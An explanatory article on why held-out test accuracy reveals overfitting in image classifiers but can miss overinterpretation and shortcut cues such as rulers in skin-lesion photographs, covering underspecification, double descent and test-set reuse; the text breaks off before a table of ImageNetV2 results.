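# Overfitting and overinterpretation: why reduced test accuracy diagnoses one but not the other

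## What overfitting and overinterpretation are

Overfitting and overinterpretation are two faults of machine-learning models, programs that learn a task from labelled examples. A model overfits when it learns patterns that occur only by chance in its training examples, which makes it less accurate on new examples from the same source. A model overinterprets when it finds strong evidence for an answer in parts of the input that mean nothing to a person. Overinterpretation does not necessarily reduce accuracy on new examples, because a pattern that looks like nonsense can still predict the right answer throughout a dataset. Testing a model on examples it has not seen, which is the usual check, therefore detects overfitting but can miss overinterpretation.

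### Classifiers and their tests

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and that probability is its confidence. A prediction can be wrong even when its confidence is 0.99.

An image classifier learns how to turn pixels into probabilities from examples, rather than following a rule that an engineer wrote. Engineers gather images labelled with the correct answers (the training set), and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with those answers. The engineers also set aside other labelled images as a held-out test set. Test accuracy is the share of these images that the finished classifier gets right.

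Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, followed this procedure with photographs of skin lesions. They used 127,463 images to train and tune a convolutional neural network, a common design for image classifiers, and tested it on 1,942 others whose diagnoses came from biopsies. They kept photographs of the same lesion out of both sets, because the network could otherwise classify a test image correctly by having memorized the lesion in training. For each test image, the network estimated the probability of malignancy, and the researchers counted the image as malignant if that probability was at least a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Across the range of thresholds, the network performed about as well as the dermatologists who judged the same images, with at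 least 21 dermatologists in each comparison.

Test accuracy estimates how well the classifier would do on all the images that the same process could produce. Statisticians call that process, which generates inputs together with their labels, a distribution. For skin photographs, the process includes the patients, the clinics, the cameras and the habits of the doctors who take the pictures. New photographs from the same process are in-distribution, while photographs from a hospital with different equipment and habits are out-of-distribution. An ordinary held-out test contains no out-of-distribution photographs.

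### Overfitting

Suppose ten measurements follow a straight line, except that each is off by exactly one unit, up or down, depending on a coin toss. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points, so its error on them is zero. If the measurements are repeated at the same ten places with new coin tosses, the curve still includes the old errors. It is exactly right where the new toss matches the old one and off by two where it doesn't. Its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. The straight line is always off by one, so its squared error is 1 on both the old and new measurements. The curve has a higher error than the line on the new measurements because it was fitted to the old coin tosses as well as to the underlying trend.

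The same comparison works for classifiers. The generalization gap is a classifier's accuracy on the training set minus its accuracy on fresh data from the same distribution. A classifier that has learned chance patterns in its training set will have a large gap.

A model that fits its training set perfectly has not necessarily overfit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which explains the issue for philosophers, starts from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones, so that there was nothing left to learn, and popular deep networks fitted the random labels easily. These networks can therefore memorize their training data, yet networks that fit real data perfectly are often accurate on new images as well. Whether a model overfits depends on how it performs on fresh data, and the curve through the ten points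 overfits because it does worse on such data than the line.

### Overinterpretation

The term "overinterpretation" comes from *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* by Carter, Jain and colleagues, a March 2020 preprint that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. By their definition, a model overinterprets when it draws "strong class-evidence" from parts of a picture that have "no semantically salient features". Class-evidence is whatever raises the model's confidence in a class. A salient feature is one that a person recognizes as relevant to the label, such as the wings in a picture of an aeroplane.

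"Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies" treated a classifier in its experiments as overinterpreting when it relied on a pattern that carried over to test data but had no meaning for people. For example, the paper reported classifiers that stayed confident with 95% of an image masked, relying on remaining pixels in which people could make out very little.

Carter and colleagues wrote that the two faults are related, but that a fall in test accuracy can reveal overfitting. A model that overinterprets may instead be using a real statistical signal in the distribution, one that comes from some peculiarity of how the data came about. The model then decides by "statistically valid criteria" and can excel at benchmarks, the public datasets on which researchers compare models. Evaluation by accuracy therefore cannot diagnose overinterpretation, according to *Nonsense can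 make sense to machine-learning models*, an account of the work from MIT's computer science department (EECS). In that account, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem".

The definition of overinterpretation does not require the meaningless pattern to be reliable. A model could draw strong evidence from specks that happened to occur with a label only in the training sample. That model would both overfit and overinterpret, and its lower accuracy on held-out data would reveal the problem. The troublesome case, which the working criterion picks out, is a pattern that is meaningless to people but still predictive.

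### The skin-cancer classifier and the rulers

Carter and colleagues introduce the idea with a cancer classifier that scored well on benchmark data but based its decisions on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put the rulers there because they already suspected cancer. The example illustrates the idea well, but the evidence for it is weaker than this account suggests.

The reference is to a 2017 news article by Neel V. Patel in The Daily Beast. Patel interviewed Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who worked on the skin-lesion network described above. Novoa explained that dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so the algorithm was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the image had a ruler in it. He presented this as a bias that the algorithm had learned. The article gives no figures and describes no experiment.

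The medical study behind the interview, by Esteva and colleagues, never mentions rulers. If anything, its results suggest that the network did not rely on them. The researchers drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the output, and concluded that the network relied mostly on the lesions rather than the background. They showed maps for nine example images, too few to rule out an effect of rulers in others.

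The remaining evidence is a public statement by a member of the team that rulers made a malignant verdict more likely. Neither the article nor the study reports how much more likely, or describes the obvious experiment of removing the ruler from an image to see whether the verdict changes. That experiment matters because images with rulers contain more cancers, so even a classifier that ignored rulers would call them malignant more often if it judged the lesions correctly. Novoa may well have had better grounds than the article records. Still, "more likely to call a tumor malignant" is a weaker claim than basing decisions on rulers. Some retellings make the stronger claim, such as Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, which describes the network as "actually" looking for the ruler.

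Other skin-image classifiers provide better support for the general phenomenon. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, 2,282 of them malignant. By their own "very rough" count, a ruler or other measure appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Taken at face value, those rates mean that about 23% of images with a ruler were malignant, compared with 11% of the whole collection, so a ruler was a useful hint but not enough for a diagnosis. But the researchers weighted the two classes equally in training, as is common when one class is rare, and this raises the 23% to 72%. Maps of which image regions mattered to the output suggest that their networks learned to exploit the rulers.

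Later work supports this, but should be read with some caution. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labels the internal units of a skin-lesion network and reports one that responds to measurement scale bars. The network used this unit slightly more for melanoma. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a ruler that recurs in the upper right corner of images in HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset. The paper's attribution maps kept highlighting the ruler, which the paper explains by the mapping method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. A highlighted ruler alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier depends on it.

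### Clever Hans, shortcuts and adversarial examples

Psychologists had met a similar problem in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people concluded that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also needed a questioner who knew the answer. He was watching the questioner's posture and face, which unconsciously grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last tap. More exhibitions of the usual kind would only have improved his record, because an informed questioner would have been in view at every one.

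Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They examined an older type of classifier that recognized horses with high test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the corner that named the source of the image. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The published ruler story includes no experiment of this kind. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the model had "overfitted" the dataset, and their quotation marks are apt because the tag also predicted horses in the test images, so test accuracy stayed high.

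Machine-learning researchers use the broader term "shortcut learning" for such behaviour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. Overinterpretation is instead defined by what a person can see in the evidence, though the two categories overlap considerably. The horse tag is a shortcut but not a case of overinterpretation, because anyone can read it. A scatter of pixels that meant nothing to people but predicted the class in every setting would be overinterpretation without being a shortcut.

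*When more precision is worse* (2026) separates overfitting from shortcut learning in another way. In its account, an overfitted model uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, while a model with a shortcut uses them instead. The distinction is useful but does not match what a test can detect. A classifier that relies mainly on the lesion but also gives some weight to a ruler would count as overfitted by this definition, yet it may do as well on new images from the same clinics as on its training images. Whether accuracy falls depends on whether the feature still predicts the label in new data.

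Adversarial examples, a less closely related problem, are inputs that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The alteration adds information that was never in the photograph. Overinterpretation requires no alteration, since the classifier's evidence consists of original pixels with their original values, and this evidence usually supports the right answer. Training a network to withstand adversarial alterations does not remove overinterpretation, and Carter and colleagues found signs of it in a network trained this way.

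### Recognizable cues and meaningless patterns

There is a tension in how the paper that coined "overinterpretation" uses the term. Its opening example is the ruler, which anyone can recognize. A few paragraphs later, Carter and colleagues distinguish their finding from the horse tags because the tags are "still human-interpretable", whereas the patterns they found are meaningless to people. Yet in their results they count as overinterpretation a "pizza" classification that relies on the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and a "giant panda" classification that uses bamboo.

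"Salient" seems to have two readings here. On the narrow reading, a region lacks salient features if a person can make nothing of it, so relying on rulers, tags or bamboo is not overinterpretation. On the wide reading, a region lacks salient features if nothing in it shows what the label names, so relying on a ruler to identify a tumour or a plate to identify pizza does count. Even the wide reading is awkward in the ruler case, because a dermatologist who sees a ruler knows that a colleague was worried. Whether human recognition is the right standard is a separate dispute.

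Both kinds of evidence can predict the label in held-out data, so an accuracy test can fail to reveal either. The discussion below therefore covers both, under separate names. A *recognizable cue* is something a person can identify once it is pointed out, like the ruler or the source tag. A *meaningless pattern* is a set of pixels or words in which people can't identify anything, and overinterpretation in the narrow sense concerns only these patterns. The difference affects what an investigator can do. Someone who suspects rulers can count them, crop them out or paste them into other pictures. Nobody would come to suspect a scatter of pixels by looking through the dataset, so a search for meaningless patterns has to start from the model.

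## Why held-out accuracy reveals one fault and not the other

Overfitting raises a classifier's error on held-out images, but reliance on a ruler or a meaningless pattern can leave that error unchanged or lower it. The argument uses only basic probability and holds for any classifier, regardless of how it works internally.

### What a test score estimates

Let D be the distribution, X an input drawn from it and Y the correct label. A classifier is then a rule h that assigns a label h(X) to every input. Its risk is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from D:

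R(h) = Pr[h(X) ≠ Y]

Accuracy on D is 1 − R(h). Nobody can compute the risk R(h) exactly, so researchers use averages over the examples they have instead. The training error is the share of training examples that h gets wrong, and the test error, T(h), is the share of the n held-out examples it gets wrong.

The test error is a good estimate of the risk if the test examples are independent draws from D and nobody used them in choosing h. Each test example then works like the toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h), and T(h) is the proportion of wrongs in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far such a proportion is likely to stray:

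Pr[ |T(h) − R(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence, t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,942 independent images, the size of the test set for the skin-lesion network described earlier, it is 3.1 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Hoeffding's margin is wide because it covers the worst case. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives only about 0.6 points at n = 10,000.

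The inequality involves the risk and the number of test examples, but not how h reaches its answers. Held-out testing therefore estimates accuracy on D equally well whether h relies on the ruler or the lesion. This makes it useful, because an engineer can trust the score of a network that nobody understands, but it also means the score reveals little about what the network has learned.

### Why the test catches a memorizer

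The coin-toss argument fails for the training error, because the training algorithm adjusted h to fit those labels. How far the training error can stray from the risk depends on how many rules the algorithm had to choose from. Suppose there are M candidate rules, fixed before the m training examples are collected. Adding up the chances that each one has a misleading training error shows that, with 95% confidence, every candidate's training error is within √(ln(40M) / (2m)) of its risk. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is 2.3 percentage points, so the training error is still close to the risk when the number of candidates is modest.

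Large neural networks offer far more rules to choose from. A network that can fit any assignment of two labels to m photographs contains at least 2^m different rules. The margin therefore exceeds 58 points however large m is, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The random-label experiment showed that popular networks have this kind of freedom, so we cannot conclude from their training error alone that their risk is low.

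An extreme case is a program that stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random on any other. If half of all photographs show malignant lesions, its training error is zero and its risk is one half. Its chance of scoring 55% or better on 10,000 fresh photographs is at most exp(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. The test detects the fault because the fault is poor accuracy on fresh data from D, which the test measures.

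An engineer still needs something to compare the test score with, such as the training score or a simpler model's score, since 85% could be excellent on a hard task. The test score also becomes a less reliable estimate of accuracy on new data if the engineer repeatedly uses the same test set to choose between models.

### Rules that accuracy cannot separate

Now take two rules, g and h, and let ε be the probability that they give different labels to an input from D. Their risks can differ by at most ε:

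|R(g) − R(h)| ≤ ε

When the rules agree on an input, they are both right or both wrong, so that input adds the same amount to both risks. The risks can differ only because of inputs on which the rules disagree, and those make up a fraction ε of the total.

Suppose that in D every malignant lesion has a ruler beside it and no benign lesion does. Then a rule that recognizes cancer perfectly and a rule that checks for a ruler classify every photograph the same way, so ε is zero. They will get identical scores on any test set from D, however large. At a clinic that photographs lesions without rulers, the ruler rule classifies every lesion as benign.

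Real cues rarely match that exactly, but a small ε causes much the same problem. If two rules differ on one photograph in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no photograph on which they differ. Even a larger ε doesn't guarantee a difference in accuracy, because cases that only g gets right can cancel cases that only h gets right.

This cancelling happens in real networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. The networks averaged 94.42% on the test set. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as one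 of them makes a mistake. At that rate, two of these networks would disagree on roughly 5 or 6 images in 100. Yet Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracies on the distribution differed by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

A larger test set therefore narrows the margin of error around R(h) but doesn't show which of the many rules with that risk the model follows. An investigator with two candidate rules written out could learn more by comparing their answers image by image. But a trained network doesn't come with its rule written out, and nobody would think to propose a candidate rule that depends on a meaningless pattern.

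Separating rules that agree throughout D requires finding or making inputs on which they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest such test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. The paper relates this test to query-by-committee, an older technique that labels the examples on which a learner's candidate rules disagree. Held-out testing instead draws examples at random from the one distribution on which the rules may hardly disagree.

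### The ruler calculation

In the cases so far, the unintended cue predicted no better than the intended evidence. It can also predict better, and then choosing models by test score favors those that rely on the cue.

Suppose half the photographs from a clinic show malignant lesions and half show benign ones. A ruler appears in 90% of the malignant photographs and 10% of the benign ones. The lesion's appearance alone gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time. Among lesions with the same diagnosis, the ruler's presence is independent of appearance, so a malignant lesion that looks benign is as likely to have a ruler beside it as one that looks malignant. At a second clinic, half the lesions are also malignant, but staff put rulers in half of all photographs regardless of diagnosis.

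The lesion rule classifies by the lesion's appearance, and the ruler rule predicts "malignant" whenever a ruler is present. The expected accuracies of both rules and the memorizer are given below.

| Rule | Training set | Held-out test set | New clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizer | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Lesion rule | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Ruler rule | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The memorizer's failure shows up as a 50-point generalization gap. The ruler rule has no gap and the best test score of the three, but it does no better than guessing at the new clinic.

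A natural hope is that a flexible model would combine the two signals and let the lesion correct the ruler. Counting the cases shows otherwise. Out of 10,000 photographs from the original clinic, the expected numbers are:

| Ruler? | Look of the lesion | Malignant | Benign | Most accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Malignant | 3,825 | 75 | Malignant |
| Yes | Benign | 675 | 425 | Malignant |
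| No | Malignant | 425 | 675 | Benign |
| No | Benign | 75 | 3,825 | Benign |

A rule that sees only these two signals has to give one answer for each row, and it gets the most photographs right by choosing the more common class in that row. In the two middle rows, where the signals conflict, that means following the ruler. The best such rule is therefore the ruler rule, which gets 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs right and gives the same answers however the lesion looks.

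The table also shows that two rules can disagree often and still have similar accuracies. The lesion rule and the ruler rule differ on 22% of the photographs, but their accuracies are only 5 points apart, because only the ruler rule is right on 13.5% of the photographs and only the lesion rule is right on 8.5%.

More test data makes the engineer more likely to choose the wrong rule. With 100 test photographs, the lesion rule would beat the ruler rule by luck about one time in eight. With 10,000, its chance of tying or winning is below 4 in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality. The larger test set gives a better estimate of accuracy on D, so the engineer picks the ruler rule with more confidence. In an experiment on images with watermarks, the shortcut model also scored higher in-distribution.

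Rieger and colleagues' rough count found measures in 13% of malignant images and 5% of benign ones, which suggests that a ruler is a much weaker cue than one that outperforms the lesion. At those rates, if the lesion signal is 85% accurate and the classes are equal in size, the most accurate rule is to follow the lesion every time.

The ruler would still affect the probabilities, even when it doesn't outweigh the proper evidence. A lesion that looks benign has a 14% chance of being malignant if there is no ruler and a 31% chance if there is one. A doctor who investigates every lesion with a risk above 25%, to avoid missing cancers, would therefore investigate this one only if there were a ruler. Those probabilities are correct for the original clinic, so using the ruler will improve the model's score on any in-distribution measure that rewards accurate probabilities.

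### When several rules tie

If the lesion's appearance were 90% accurate instead of 85%, matching the ruler, both rules would score 90% at the original clinic. A rule that labels a lesion malignant if either sign is present would also score 90%, since it would correctly classify 99% of malignant lesions and 81% of benign ones. At the new clinic, the lesion rule would still score 90%, but the either-sign rule would fall to 70% and the ruler rule to 50%. Because all three rules are equally accurate at the original clinic, which one a network learns depends on something else, such as its design or the random seed.

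D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this situation its current name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022; preprint November 2020). They use "pipeline" to mean the whole process that produces a model, including the data, the network design and the training procedure. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

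The statistician Leo Breiman had already observed in 2001 that many models can fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The newer study showed, across many practical applications, that such models can behave differently once conditions change.

They ran the same pipeline repeatedly with different random seeds, checked that the resulting models scored almost the same on held-out data, and then gave them all a stress test, which probes behaviour outside the usual conditions. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across networks. On pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the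 standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Not every stress test separated the networks so clearly. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the networks did about equally badly, with an average accuracy of 25.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The researchers ran comparable experiments on medical images, language and health records. For instance, classifiers trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs diverged on images from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

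D'Amour and colleagues separate these ties from what they regard as structural failures, in which the best rule on the training distribution is the wrong one for deployment. The original ruler example, where the ruler is 90% accurate and the lesion 85%, is a structural failure. When rules tie, an engineer can switch to a better one without losing any test accuracy. Giving up the ruler, however, lowers held-out accuracy by 5 points, so anyone who judges models by that score alone will conclude that the model has got worse.

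Experiments on overinterpretation also suggest that networks can tie on test accuracy while relying on different pixels. Carter and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with the common ResNet18 design and kept only the 5% of pixels in each test image that best supported its prediction. The network classified these reduced images with 94.8% accuracy. A second network, with the same design and training data but different random starting values, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Networks of this design averaged about 95% on full images, with little variation between runs, so test accuracy would not have distinguished the two. Carter and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 classification is "highly underdetermined". However, the reduced images are unlike anything in the ordinary test set, so the 25.8% reflects both which pixels the second network normally uses and how it handles unfamiliar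 inputs.

### How well the evidence has held up

Part of the spread in accuracy between retrained models is noise from the test set. A network may do well on a particular set of images because its mistakes happen to fall on other images. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and checked whether the networks that did best on one half also beat the average on the other. After full-length training, the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

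He then derived a formula that subtracts the variation expected from independent mistakes on individual images. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.15 points on the test set but only about 0.03 points on the distribution from which the test set was drawn. The 1.4-point gap between the best and worst runs was therefore almost entirely luck.

Models that are practically identical on the training distribution do diverge when the distribution shifts, even with the noise removed. Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 ImageNet networks and found that the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces the photographs with drawings. Noise therefore does not explain the wide spread on the stress test, so the correction does not undermine the underspecification study. The divergence is small in absolute terms,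 however. On average, 50 runs would contain a pair of networks more than one point apart on the drawings, compared with the 40 points that separate tied rules in the ruler example.

Jordan also found that training runs do not always perform equally well on held-out data. When he adapted BERT-Large, a language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the true in-distribution accuracy varied between seeds by 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. When a training procedure is as unstable as the one for BERT-Large, held-out accuracy can identify the better runs.

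These findings matter for how researchers compare models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-image classification papers had more than a 5% probability of falsely claiming that one method outperformed another. The paper adds variation between seeds to that calculation and finds by simulation that researchers then need stronger evidence for such a claim. It describes this work as preliminary. If much of the measured variation between seeds is test-set noise, as on CIFAR-10, the adjustment may count some of the same uncertainty twice.

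In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) challenged the pessimistic reading more directly. They compared models that varied in design, training time and amount of data, and found that accuracy on the original distribution strongly predicted accuracy on many shifted ones. These included new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. On this evidence, an engineer who picks the model with the higher test score will usually get the better model for new conditions too.

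The two results are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, whereas the underspecification experiments compared models with the same test score. Even when the overall trend is strong, models with the same score can perform differently on other data. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions to the trend, with weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images.

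In some cases the relationship reverses, as it does between the lesion rule and the ruler rule. Teney, Oh and Lin (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on several real datasets, models that did better under the new conditions did worse on the original test. They argue that earlier studies could miss these cases because of how they selected models. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest in-distribution scores exclude the counterexamples.

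*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. It also proved a lower bound on out-of-distribution error for a simple linear classifier under such conditions. Together these studies suggest that higher test accuracy is a reasonable predictor of performance under ordinary shifts, but a poor one where a strong unintended cue is likely to stop being predictive.

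*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists stress tests that researchers have adopted in medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction. It also describes a proposal by Hinns and colleagues to compare the explanations of models from the same pipeline. If the explanations differ, the training data probably did not determine which rule the models learned.

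However, comparing retrained models works only when the competing features predict equally well. If the ruler is the better predictor in the training distribution, every successful run may learn to rely on it. The models will then agree on ordinary photographs, give similar explanations and all fail at the new clinic.

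## Diagnosing overfitting from a fall in accuracy

To check a model for overfitting, an engineer first compares its training accuracy with its held-out accuracy, both of which every training run produces. If the result is unclear, the engineer can look at the learning curves, train a simpler model for comparison or, as the most expensive option, collect a new test set from the same source.

### Training accuracy and held-out accuracy

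Suppose a skin-lesion classifier labels 80% of its training images and 79% of held-out images correctly. It has memorized very little, so most of its mistakes must have another cause. The images may be hard, or the model may be too simple to capture the pattern (underfitting). If the scores are instead 100% and 79%, the classifier has learned something about the training images that doesn't carry over to others. The gap alone doesn't show that this made the classifier worse on new images. Another classifier that scored 75% on both sets would have no gap but would still be worse.

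Perfect training accuracy is also weak evidence of harmful overfitting. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) trained simple networks of increasing size on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The network with 6,514 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 97.1% on the training images and 89.7% on the test images. The network with 27,562 parameters fitted every training image and scored 95.4% on the test images. A network with about 93 times as many parameters as training images also fitted every training image, and its test accuracy was higher still, at 96.9%.

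### Learning curves

A learning curve shows the error on the training images and on held-out images after each pass through the training set, or epoch. In the textbook case, both errors fall at first, then the held-out error rises while the training error keeps falling. If the rise is larger than chance would explain, the later epochs caused overfitting. The common remedy, early stopping, is to keep the version of the model with the lowest held-out error.

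It helps to plot accuracy as well as loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise while accuracy stays the same if the model assigns higher probability to the same wrong answers.

A rise in held-out error may also be temporary. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with random labels on some of the training images. The smallest networks kept improving. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, test error fell and then rose, as textbooks describe, so early stopping worked best. In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again, and in some settings it ended below its first low point. Someone who stopped training a large network during the rise could correctly say that it was overfitting at that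 epoch, but more training would eventually have reduced its test error.

This second fall seems to depend on mislabelled training data. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of random labels and found no second fall at any network width when the share was below 2.5%. For a ResNet18 of standard width with 2.5% to 5% random labels, test error was lowest at the end of training. In other conditions the first low point was lower, so stopping early gave better results. An engineer training a large network on noisy labels therefore has reason to keep training before interpreting the curve.

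Another kind of learning curve plots held-out error against the number of training examples. Chance patterns in a sample matter less as the sample grows, so more data usually reduces overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues found exceptions here too. Some translation models of intermediate size did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

### Comparison with a simpler model

Next, the engineer can train a comparison model with less freedom to fit the data. It might have fewer parameters or use regularization, which discourages complicated fits. Ridge regularization, for example, penalizes large parameter values. If the comparison model fits the training set less closely but is more accurate on held-out data by more than the margin of error, the original has overfitted. If the original is more accurate on held-out data, it is the better of the two despite its larger gap between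 training and held-out accuracy, although another model might still outperform it.

The traditional explanation of overfitting divides a model's expected error into bias, variance and noise that no model could predict. Bias is the error that remains because the model is too rigid. Variance measures how much its predictions would change if it learned from a different sample. As a model gains parameters, its bias falls and its variance grows, so test error should follow a single U-shaped curve. If a model is past the bottom of the U, making it smaller should reduce its test error.

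Many models instead show double descent, a name that Belkin and colleagues introduced in 2018. As the number of parameters increases, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to about three decades earlier and notes that it also occurs in linear models.

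Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the version without a ridge penalty one of the cleanest solvable examples. Hastie and colleagues solved it for n training examples, p parameters and label noise with variance σ², where the inputs are independent with equal variance and n and p are both large. Below the threshold (p < n), fitting the noise adds σ²p/(n − p) to the expected squared error on new data. Above it (p > n), many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest parameter norm adds σ²n/(p − n).

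With 1,000 examples, a model with 500 parameters adds error equal to the noise variance. The added error is nine times the noise variance at 900 parameters and ten times at 1,100. It falls back to the noise variance at 2,000 parameters and to a ninth of it at 10,000. The solution with the smallest parameters also shrinks part of the real signal, so the total error is not necessarily lower past the peak than before it.

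Nakkiran and colleagues give an intuitive explanation of the same effect in neural networks. At the threshold, there is effectively only one way to fit all the training examples, and forcing the model to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on other predictions. Seven years later, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still calls a complete theory elusive.

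The peak in test error can be very high. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) trained models on 629 images of handwritten digits, 20% of them deliberately mislabelled. Each model computed a set of fixed random features from the image and learned only how to weight them. With 629 features, one for each training image, test error reached 88%, barely better than the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The error fell again with more features, and a small ridge penalty removed the peak.

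A model at that peak has overfitted badly, and either a smaller or a much larger one would be more accurate on the test set. An engineer who tries only smaller models will correctly diagnose overfitting but may miss a much larger model that performs better still.

Statisticians use the term "benign overfitting" for a model that fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts well on fresh data. Such a model has not overfitted in the sense used here. Sheppert (2026), in *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, explains how this can happen by distinguishing nominal capacity, the number of parameters, from effective capacity, the range of functions that the training procedure explores. Effective capacity can be far smaller, so a parameter count cannot replace a measurement on held-out data.

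### When the test set has helped to choose the model

All these comparisons assume that the held-out score is a fair estimate of accuracy on fresh data. Early stopping weakens this assumption, because the engineer uses held-out labels to decide which version to keep. Careful engineers therefore divide the held-out data into a validation set for such choices and a test set for the final score. On public benchmarks, however, researchers have often compared and tuned models on the same test images for years.

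Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on 10,000 test images, half of them malignant. The best will score about 51.6%, so choosing it inflates the score by less than two points. But an engineer could reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000. Each classifier is now right slightly more than half the time on these images, and the vote combines those small advantages. It will score about 60% on the test set and 50% on new images.

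In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) use the term "adaptive overfitting" for overfitting caused by reuse of the test set. The reported score stays high, so the right check is whether accuracy falls on a new test set collected from the same source.

### CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

CIFAR-10 was a good candidate for such a check because its makers had documented how they chose its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under keywords. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) assembled about 2,000 images from that collection that were not in CIFAR-10. They matched CIFAR-10's mix of keywords within each class, so that "airplane", for instance, had the same large share of stealth bombers. One researcher selected images under the original labelling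 instructions and another reviewed them. The team removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifiers until the new set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

All 30 models they tested did worse on the new images. A year later the same group tested more models and built a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of the original validation images, and kept to uploads from a similar period. The accuracies of some representative models in the 2019 study are below.

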